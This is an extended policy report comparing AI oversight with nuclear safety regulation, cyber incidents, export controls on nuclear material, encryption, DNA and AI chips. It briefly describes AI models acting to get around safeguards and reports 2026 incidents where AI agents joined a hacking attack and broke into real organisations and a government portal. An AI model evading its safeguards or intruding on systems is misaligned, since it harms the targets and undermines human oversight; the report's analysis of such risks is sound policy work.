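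AI companies also use layers of safeguards, such as sealed test environments, monitoring and training a model to refuse harmful requests. Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail would be riskier than for a reactor, because a model that can defeat one layer may be able to defeat the others. A model might also act to get around its safeguards, which a reactor's parts don't do.

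### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from its second reactor. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained out of the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency flow to a trickle. By the time anyone understood what was wrong, the reactor was beyond repair. Researchers later found that about half the core had melted. The containment building held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of some 66 million in the reactor.

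President Jimmy Carter appointed twelve people, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) took more than 150 formal depositions, heard sworn testimony and reported in six months. It agreed that the operators had turned a minor fault into a major accident, but it also found that their training had barely covered serious accidents and that the written procedures could be read as instructions to do what they did. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and no instrument directly warned that the cooling water was turning to steam.

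Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, studied an incident at another plant where operators had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He strongly urged his company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. The Kemeny Commission found similar warnings inside the NRC that nobody had followed up.

The regulators had also prepared for the wrong kind of accident. The 1972 hearings were about huge pipe breaks, which happen so fast that machines must respond automatically. Small leaks are far more common, and they develop slowly enough for people to make mistakes. The commission concluded that the NRC and the industry had come to mistake compliance with a mass of complicated rules for safety.

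The physical harm was very small. One projection was an average of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. That average implies roughly a 50 per cent chance of no extra deaths, 35 per cent of one and 12 per cent of two. The commission thought the worst effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress. It estimated the financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion or more.

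The accident also gave good reason to distrust the official estimate of the risk, though a single accident cannot establish the true rate. In 1975 a government study directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen had estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The industry had accumulated some 400 reactor-years before the accident, according to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt by then was only about 2 per cent.

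The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year. It wrote new rules on training, shifts and control rooms, and placed at least two of its inspectors at every site. It also set up an office to study malfunctions across all plants, because similar malfunctions had happened elsewhere and nobody had passed the information on. These changes addressed the causes of the accident, which regulators do not always do after a disaster.

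### The industry's own inspectors

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to each plant to watch people work and grade what they see. The reports are confidential, so plant managers can be frank.

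INPO has no legal powers, but it can put pressure on weak operators. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed annual session where the utilities' chief executives see their plants ranked from best to worst. If a plant does not improve, INPO goes to the company's board. A plant's grade also affects its insurance, and the utilities' insurer requires them to join INPO. The utilities all had a motive to accept this because they shared costs under the Price-Anderson Act and feared that another meltdown anywhere might close them all. Some members nevertheless challenged INPO in its first five years.

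Wallace, a former utility executive, reports that a typical plant in the 1980s produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and that by 2011 it produced 91 per cent. Wallace also reports that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year at each plant to none, and that radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its former level.

He credits INPO and self-regulation, but the NRC was tightening its rules and adding inspectors during the same years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. When states deregulated their electricity markets in the 1990s, owners could profit from every extra hour a plant ran, and larger companies bought up plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that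 these changes raised the plants' output by about 10 per cent. That explains a good part of the later rise in output, but not the improvements in the 1980s. There is no comparison group of American reactors without INPO, so INPO's share of the improvement remains uncertain.

The figures are also better evidence of smooth running than of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had run well for years, found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had allowed the owner to put off the inspection that revealed it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, had already accused the NRC of letting serious problems persist for years. The blogger Jack Devanney thinks INPO's inspectors were better than the government's.

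After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, the co-chairman of the official inquiry wanted a body like INPO for offshore drilling. He said it would need a government regulator "very strongly" behind it, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The American Petroleum Institute already wrote safety standards for the oil industry, but unlike INPO, which does not lobby, it was also the industry's chief lobbyist. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the institute's standards had sunk to a level almost any company could meet. The federal regulator then adopted many of those standards as law.

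*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, October 2026) recommends the nuclear industry's example to AI companies, since a disaster at one would hurt them all. AI companies do share that risk, but they have no shared insurance pool and no federal regulator ready to take over if their own inspectors fail. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia to run its reactor better, but AI companies are direct competitors, and an inspector on loan from a rival could take home secrets worth billions.

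### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. A design mistake made it copy itself so often that machines slowed to a standstill, though it did not destroy files. By a common estimate, it hit 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. A court later sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine.

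Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency funded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). It took reports of attacks and security flaws, worked with manufacturers on repairs and warned users, but it could not order anyone to report or fix a flaw. The centre counted six incidents in 1988 and more than 137,000 in 2003, after which it stopped publishing the number. The internet had grown enormously, so the increase does not show that the centre failed, but because it could only advise, it had little influence over companies that kept selling insecure software. Congress did not pass a general requirement for critical infrastructure operators to report serious attacks until 2022.

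A regulator was unlikely in 1988 because the worm killed nobody and its victims, mostly universities and research laboratories, recovered within days. There was also no licensed industry to regulate. The volunteers' quick, informal repair strengthened the belief that engineers could look after the network themselves.

### Why some accidents lead to reform

An accident's severity only partly explains whether it leads to reform. Three Mile Island probably killed no one, but it changed the nuclear industry. Between 1996 and 2009, companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico lost control of wells 79 times, yet oil industry lobbyists still held off a rule requiring every operator to have a full safety management system. The US government imposed the rule only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar one.

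Learning from accidents is easier when somebody already has the authority to act. The US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a certification system for hulls and critical equipment in 54 days, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. The Navy owned the submarines, ran the inquiry and could enforce what it learned. Even within the Navy, the people who approve designs do not answer to those responsible for cost and schedule.

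Legal powers also matter in an investigation, because the people involved in an accident usually prefer a simple explanation. "Operator error" would have suited both the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC. Near misses are common and do little harm, but they are the hardest events to learn from. As the Babcock & Wilcox memorandum shows, a warning about something that did not happen is easy to neglect unless someone is responsible for resolving it.

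### The AI incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the two leading AI companies disclosed several accidents with autonomous agents. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, and reported a fourth incident in September. On 23 September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked into the Australian government's Medicare portal, as Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* recounts.

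Nobody died in any of them, and in that respect they resemble the 1978 memorandum more than the 1979 accident. The response has depended largely on the companies. OpenAI conducted its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the companies paused some of their work. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risk, published reports in August. METR called its work a "brief independent investigation". Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, and Reuters reported that month that the Federal Trade Commission was examining the leading laboratories. The United States has no standing public body that investigates the causes of AI accidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes.

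| Accident | Main investigator | Regulator in place? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Presidential commission | Yes | New rules, resident inspectors, INPO |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Universities and federal agencies | No | A response centre without powers |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Presidential commission | Yes, but weak | Compulsory safety management |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | No federal one | Voluntary accord, bills in Congress |

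Homeland Security Newswire doubts that regulation would help, because governments controlled nuclear technology from the start and accidents still happened. Its example is the "demon core", a ball of plutonium that killed two scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1945 and 1946. But the laboratory had no independent regulator, so the accidents are an argument against letting a developer supervise itself, even when the developer is a government.

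### The accord and the new laws

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The arrangement resembles the AEC's, because the president who promises oversight also wants to win the AI race.

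Outside auditors could still be useful, especially if they had the access Amodei has proposed for evaluators, who would work inside the company much as the NRC's resident inspectors work inside a plant. But a plant owner cannot ask the NRC's inspectors to leave. Some scholars whose work Hatz reviews would have private auditors check a company's management and security, while a public body tests the most dangerous models itself.

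State laws are more binding than the accord but cover less than they seem to. California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The Hugging Face breach injured no one, so it is doubtful that California's law required OpenAI to report it. This threshold generally misses the chance to learn from failures before they cause serious harm. One of the studies in Hatz's review advises developers to decide in advance which events they will report, including near misses.

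New York's law, which takes effect in January, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state licenses models before release, and Illinois doesn't either.

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers meet the markers for inspection and punishment much better than any American arrangement does. But they are new and, like the AI Kill Switch Act, they focus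 on models that a company offers to others.

### Did nuclear regulation work?

American nuclear power has had one serious accident at a commercial plant in almost seventy years, and the containment held. Safety and output both improved after the 1979 accident, so owners did not have to choose between them. Many of the changes that helped were also fairly cheap. The Kemeny Commission thought a few inexpensive changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage.

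Two New England power stations illustrate the opposing case. Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts and took four years from application to operating licence, from 1956 to 1960. Seabrook cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts and took 17 years, from 1973 to 1990. Each megawatt at Seabrook cost about 23 times as much, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for inflation. The owners of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it but never ran it commercially, because the NRC required evacuation plans after Three Mile Island and New York State refused to take part in one. According to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and later cancelled 97 of them.

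Delay also led to deaths, because utilities that did not build reactors often burned coal, whose smoke kills people every year even without an accident. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. A regulator that counts only the deaths its own industry might cause will miss the deaths from burning coal instead.

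Regulation was one of several causes of the slump. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, and high interest rates made long projects very expensive. Some of the delay also came from building ever larger plants before their designs were finished. Uncertainty may have hurt the industry more than strict rules did. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes a list of what a utility had to worry about over the next 12 to 14 years, including a hostile president, governor or regulator and an accident at another utility's plant. South Korea also regulated its reactors, but it built the same designs repeatedly and its costs fell.

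The argument has since influenced policy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. The deadline addresses a real complaint about slow reviews, but the dismissal weakens the independence that Congress created the NRC to provide.

The reforms that best fitted the causes of Three Mile Island were an inquiry with legal powers, inspectors on site, better training and an office that collected reports of malfunctions from every plant. An AI regulator could adopt all of them without a licensing process that takes years, as Seabrook's did. Such a process would be far too slow for AI models.

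## Controlling materials, equipment and knowledge

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can station inspectors at a plant in Ohio, but it has no power over a plant that a foreign government builds in secret. To keep a dangerous technology from spreading abroad, governments have mostly tried to control the things needed to make it. That has worked much better for nuclear material than for encryption software. AI has something in common with both, because its chips are scarce and its weights are easy to copy.

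### Why fissile material is a good chokepoint

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs a design and enough fissile material, and the material is much harder to get. The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project up to the end of 1945. About 84 per cent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the material, and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that access to design information has often not been enough for a country to build a weapon.

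The plants that make weapons-grade material are expensive and need special equipment that few companies sell, so the purchases can reveal a weapons programme. The material is radioactive, which helps inspectors find and measure it. Each bomb also needs its own supply, and a thief who steals enough material for one bomb cannot copy it to make more.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American controls had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

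The Non-Proliferation Treaty already required safeguards (IAEA accounting and inspections) on exported nuclear material and equipment. But it did not expressly cover technology such as plant designs, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign it. American officials worried that other exporters would not insist on safeguards if France could win the sale by offering the same goods without them.

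Kissinger wanted a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters instead of a large public conference. French diplomats feared joining what poorer countries would see as a "cartel" of nuclear haves, but France agreed to take part after Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus. Without France, Japan and West Germany would probably have stayed out. The three countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group with Britain, Canada, the Soviet Union and the United States, and it first met in London in 1975. Consensus meant that the rules could be no stricter than the most reluctant member would accept. George Vest, an American official who helped set up the group, thought the first guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons by itself.

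NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes how the group's members control nuclear exports. When a company in a member state receives a foreign order for equipment designed for an enrichment plant, it applies to its own government for an export licence. The government consults a shared list of sensitive goods and asks the buyer's government to promise to use the equipment peacefully, protect it from theft and get permission before passing it on. A buyer state without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the sale. A second list covers dual-use goods. If one member has refused to sell such an item, the others must consult that member before approving the same sale, so the buyer can't simply try another supplier.

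The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about requiring full safeguards. It resumed only after the Gulf War revealed the size of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought many dual-use goods that the group's guidelines did not cover. In 1992, members responded by adding a list of dual-use goods and requiring full safeguards.

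The group now has 48 members, and *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes it as the largest international export-control group. But it is voluntary and has no formal way to punish a member that breaks its guidelines. In 2008 its members exempted India from the full-safeguards rule, although India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation and India had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

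### How A. Q. Khan got round the controls

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked on uranium enrichment in the Netherlands in the early 1970s. He left in 1975 with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant", according to a 1979 *Washington Post* report quoted in Mian's *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (2007). The lists mattered because Pakistani industry could not make the parts, so Khan had to buy them abroad, mostly in Europe. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not renew the charges, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005).

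Pakistan later switched to better centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and Khan sold surplus parts for the old ones through many of the channels he had used for buying. According to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006), he made his first major sale in 1987, to Iran. He later sold to North Korea and Libya. In 1990 an intermediary offered Khan's help to Iraq, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap.

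Libya's order was the largest, at 10,000 centrifuges with about 100 different components each, or roughly a million parts. No single supplier had to know what the whole order was for. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* reports that a factory in Malaysia machined many of the parts and a front company in Dubai sold them on to Libya as "used machinery". Some of the manufacturing equipment was good enough for the job but not on the dual-use list. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, as saying that components "designed in one country could be manufactured in another, shipped through a third". The Nuclear Suppliers Group relied on each exporting government to recognise a suspicious sale, and Khan's network divided its purchases so that few of them looked suspicious.

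Intelligence agencies eventually broke up Khan's network. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials diverted the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed early in 2004 and received a conditional pardon. American agencies had watched him since the late 1970s, but the obstacles to stopping him were political, and better export lists would not have removed them. Washington had other priorities in Pakistan, and Pakistan's government did not want to disrupt its own bomb programme by arresting him.

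Khan's sales may have mattered less than they first appeared. Libya received an almost complete set of warhead drawings, but much of the equipment it bought was barely unpacked. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) reports that some analysts blame Libya's lack of expertise, and that some of the goods were so poor that Khan had to replace them. The CIA thought Libya had agreed to pay $100 million, while the Libyans thought it was $200 million. Iran and North Korea got much further, but both also bought a great deal on their own. Export controls made a centrifuge programme slow, expensive and dependent on unreliable sellers, though not impossible, and that was enough to stop a country as unprepared as Libya.

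### Encryption as a munition

Even after buying Khan's drawings, Libya still needed a million parts, whereas someone who wanted strong encryption in 1990 needed only a computer and a program.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was largely confined to governments. Then academics funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met communicate secretly. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them. Vermeer recounts that the agency asked NSF to stop funding the research, without success. It then warned an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break the arms-export rules. Congress held hearings on the dispute, and in 1979 the agency began talks with universities, which accepted a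 limited security review of research papers.

That compromise suited a small academic field, but it broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. The government classed strong encryption products as munitions, and by the early 1990s companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. The same computer would need 2.3 years to try every 56-bit key and about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to foreigners. In 1995 a French student used borrowed computers to break a message from the 40-bit version in eight days.

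In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip to give Americans strong encryption while preserving police access. Manufacturers would put the chip in telephones, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Civil liberties groups objected, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the US government could unlock. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. Few people bought the telephones, and the plan failed.

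The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in a 1996 report that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks. It also found some evidence that American software companies had lost sales to foreign rivals. President Clinton moved commercial encryption products off the munitions list late that year, although exporters still needed licences for strong ones.

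The courts added to the pressure. In one case, officials had let a cryptography textbook leave the country but required a licence for a disk containing the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that source code was speech. A federal appeals court agreed with him in 1999, then withdrew the ruling to hear the case again. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The government had already relaxed its rules that January, letting companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

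The restrictions weakened security long after they ended. Many websites kept the weak "export-grade" option so that old foreign browsers could still connect. In 2015, researchers described FREAK, one of the attacks on TLS that exploited such leftover options. An attacker could break an export-grade key for about $100 of rented computing time, and around a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable. Vermeer also links the practice of weakening encryption for export to flaws reported in 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services.

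Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the people security agencies worried about most could still get it. He may understate the controls' benefit, because any intelligence the NSA gained from weak foreign encryption would be secret, whereas the damage is public.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is easier to control than software but harder to control than plutonium. The genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, and nobody can recall them. But a laboratory needs physical DNA to use a sequence, and most laboratories order it from specialised companies.

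A customer sends a gene synthesis company a DNA sequence as a string of letters. Software compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a biologist examines any match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. It can then ask for more information, refuse the order or alert the authorities. Companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on standards for this screening, and its members say they account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

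A customer refused by one company can try another that doesn't screen. Screening costs money and mostly protects strangers, so it fails the *sB* > *c* test, which also explains why internet operators don't filter forged addresses. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could let some users avoid the companies altogether. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The suppliers broke no law, and a fragment is far from a virus, but the test shows how easily an order could get past voluntary checks.

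AI has made the screening harder. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could alter toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. They had warned the software's makers before making this public, and by then an update caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

American rules have moved more slowly. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. Most of its requirements had not taken effect when the May 2025 order on pathogen research directed officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. No federal law required screening when Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make it compulsory. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the European Parliament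 and the member states must approve the proposal. Britain has published voluntary guidance for companies.

### 150,000 chips and a one-terabyte file

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose a developer wanted to repeat that in 90 days with chips that can do 989 trillion calculations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40 per cent of that speed, or about 396 trillion a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would do roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ calculations.

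4.6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 150,000 chips

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $4.5 billion. At 700 watts each, they would draw 105 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023. A government could detect a project of that size from its purchases, its electricity use or satellite images.

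Suppose the finished model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The resulting one-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over an ordinary fast office connection. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. A chip of this kind typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold the weights, though a thief would probably use two standard servers with 16 chips in total. That is about one chip for every 9,400 used in training. Serving millions of customers would take many more chips, but a small group misusing the model would not need them.

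The number of chips needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls over time. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computing required by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained on 150,000 chips with 50,000 of the same chips after one year and fewer than 6,000 after three.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, compare an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. In both cases, an expensive industrial process turns a controllable input into something with both peaceful and harmful uses. They argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because regulators can detect large numbers of them, count them and keep them from particular users.

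The supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

Sastry and colleagues also explain where the comparison fails. Chips do not emit radiation, so they are harder to detect at borders. A high-capability model has many more possible uses than highly enriched uranium, so a developer's intentions are harder to infer. Releasing model weights has no close nuclear parallel, because anyone who has the weights can skip the expensive training.

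| | Costly to make | Easy to detect | Used up | Free to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes, with inspections | Yes, in a weapon | No |
| Encryption software | No | No | No | Yes |
| Synthetic DNA | No | At the supplier | In some experiments | Cheaply, in a laboratory |
| AI chips | Yes | In large numbers | No, but they age | No |
| Model weights | Yes, the first time | No | No | Yes |

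Chips also differ from fissile material in how long they stay useful. A developer can train one model after another on the same chips, so a smuggled chip remains useful for years. But chips become outdated as better ones appear, whereas plutonium made in the 1960s can still go into a weapon.

### Chip export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the export to China of AI chips above certain speeds, along with equipment for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own equipment exports in 2023. The three countries form a small suppliers' club but have no treaty or formal organisation.

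Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the 2022 rules by making a version of its chip for China that calculated just as fast as the original but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these chips. The Commerce Department extended the rules to cover them in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip to meet the new limits. Export rules shaped both chips, as they had the 40-bit browser, but the weaker chips did not endanger anyone else's security as weak encryption did.

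The Trump administration has since relaxed some of the rules. In 2025 it blocked the later chip, then agreed to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. It would review each application, require an outside laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and limit the volume to half of what American customers bought. Buyers also had to show that they would not use the chips for military purposes.

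A country that buys from the Nuclear Suppliers Group must open all its nuclear activities to inspectors, while a Chinese buyer of an H200 chip does not have to let anyone see what it trains. The American rules can therefore influence how much computing power China has, but they do not regulate how safely Chinese companies use it.

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will stay dependent on them instead of building their own. Sastry and colleagues also warned that controls encourage China to develop a supply chain without American parts. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine with help from former ASML engineers, though it had not yet produced working chips. As with Khan, knowledge left with people who had worked for the supplier. But China had been trying to make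 its own chips long before 2022, so lifting the controls might not have stopped that work. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests the controls had an effect.

Hatz describes a plan by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", under which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny chips to states that didn't join. She notes the objection that such clubs can deepen the divide between rich and poor countries. Critics say the same of the nuclear order, and French diplomats had this worry in 1975. A plan like O'Keefe's would at least give countries without a chip industry a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting the rules.

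### Smuggled chips and rented ones

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000 chips, which would have been almost enough for the Grok-3 calculation if they had all been equally fast and in one place. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about the trade. At the time, the Commerce Department had only one export-control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

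Chip smugglers have used methods similar to Khan's. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, many of them bound for China. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and falsely described the goods in the shipping papers.

Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry that would record the owner of each advanced chip, as nuclear authorities keep records of uranium. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would require chips to report their location, so that a chip sold to Malaysia could not be moved to Shenzhen undetected. Either measure would make large-scale smuggling harder, but the registry would have to include chips already in use, and the location checks would have to resist tampering by owners.

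Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres outside China without importing anything. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote access. Rented chips are easier to supervise than smuggled ones, because the owner knows who the customer is and can cut off the service.

### Open weights and the time that controls buy

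In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend export controls from chips to model weights. Its rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but it exempted openly published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A ban on publishing weights would probably face the same kind of First Amendment challenge as the encryption rules did, but nobody knows whether judges would treat a file of numbers as they treated source code written by a person.

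Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them or stop misuse by closing an account. Users can also remove many of the model's safeguards with cheap further training. But published weights let researchers examine the model independently and let companies and poorer countries use AI without depending on a few American suppliers. Whether publication is worth the risk depends on what the model can do.

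Competitors can learn from a closed model too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on the answers. Neither chip controls nor well-guarded weights would have prevented that.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed ones vary with the method and the date. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in late 2024 and an average of about three months in October 2025. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of them open, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. An average lag is little help in judging any one danger, since a model can trail in general ability and still be good enough to help a hacker.

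Sastry and colleagues expect better chips and methods to give more people access to dangerous abilities over time. They therefore see controls as a way to influence when an ability spreads, and want society to use the delay to prepare defences. For AI that hacks, this would mean using the best models to find and repair flaws in important software before a similar model becomes available to everyone, and seven months is a short time for that work.

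## The attempt to put atomic energy under international ownership, 1944-1949

Export controls can only delay the spread of a technology. In 1946 the US government, which then had the world's only atomic bombs, proposed the more radical step of putting the world's uranium and every plant that could make bomb material under the control of an international authority. The United States would eventually give up its weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of these years for people who work on AI, that influential people in a state with a technological monopoly rarely consider surrendering it.

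### Bohr's appeals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had doubted in 1939 that anyone could hide fission research from military experts. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, before the first bomb existed, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating controls, because he expected an arms race otherwise. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information but did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to existing factories. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he mainly gave the impression that he might be a security risk.

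Other early ideas were just as sketchy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, at first hoped to trade atomic information for a more liberal Soviet government. By September 1945 he had dropped that demand and suggested a covenant under which the Soviets would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. He did not say how anyone would enforce it.

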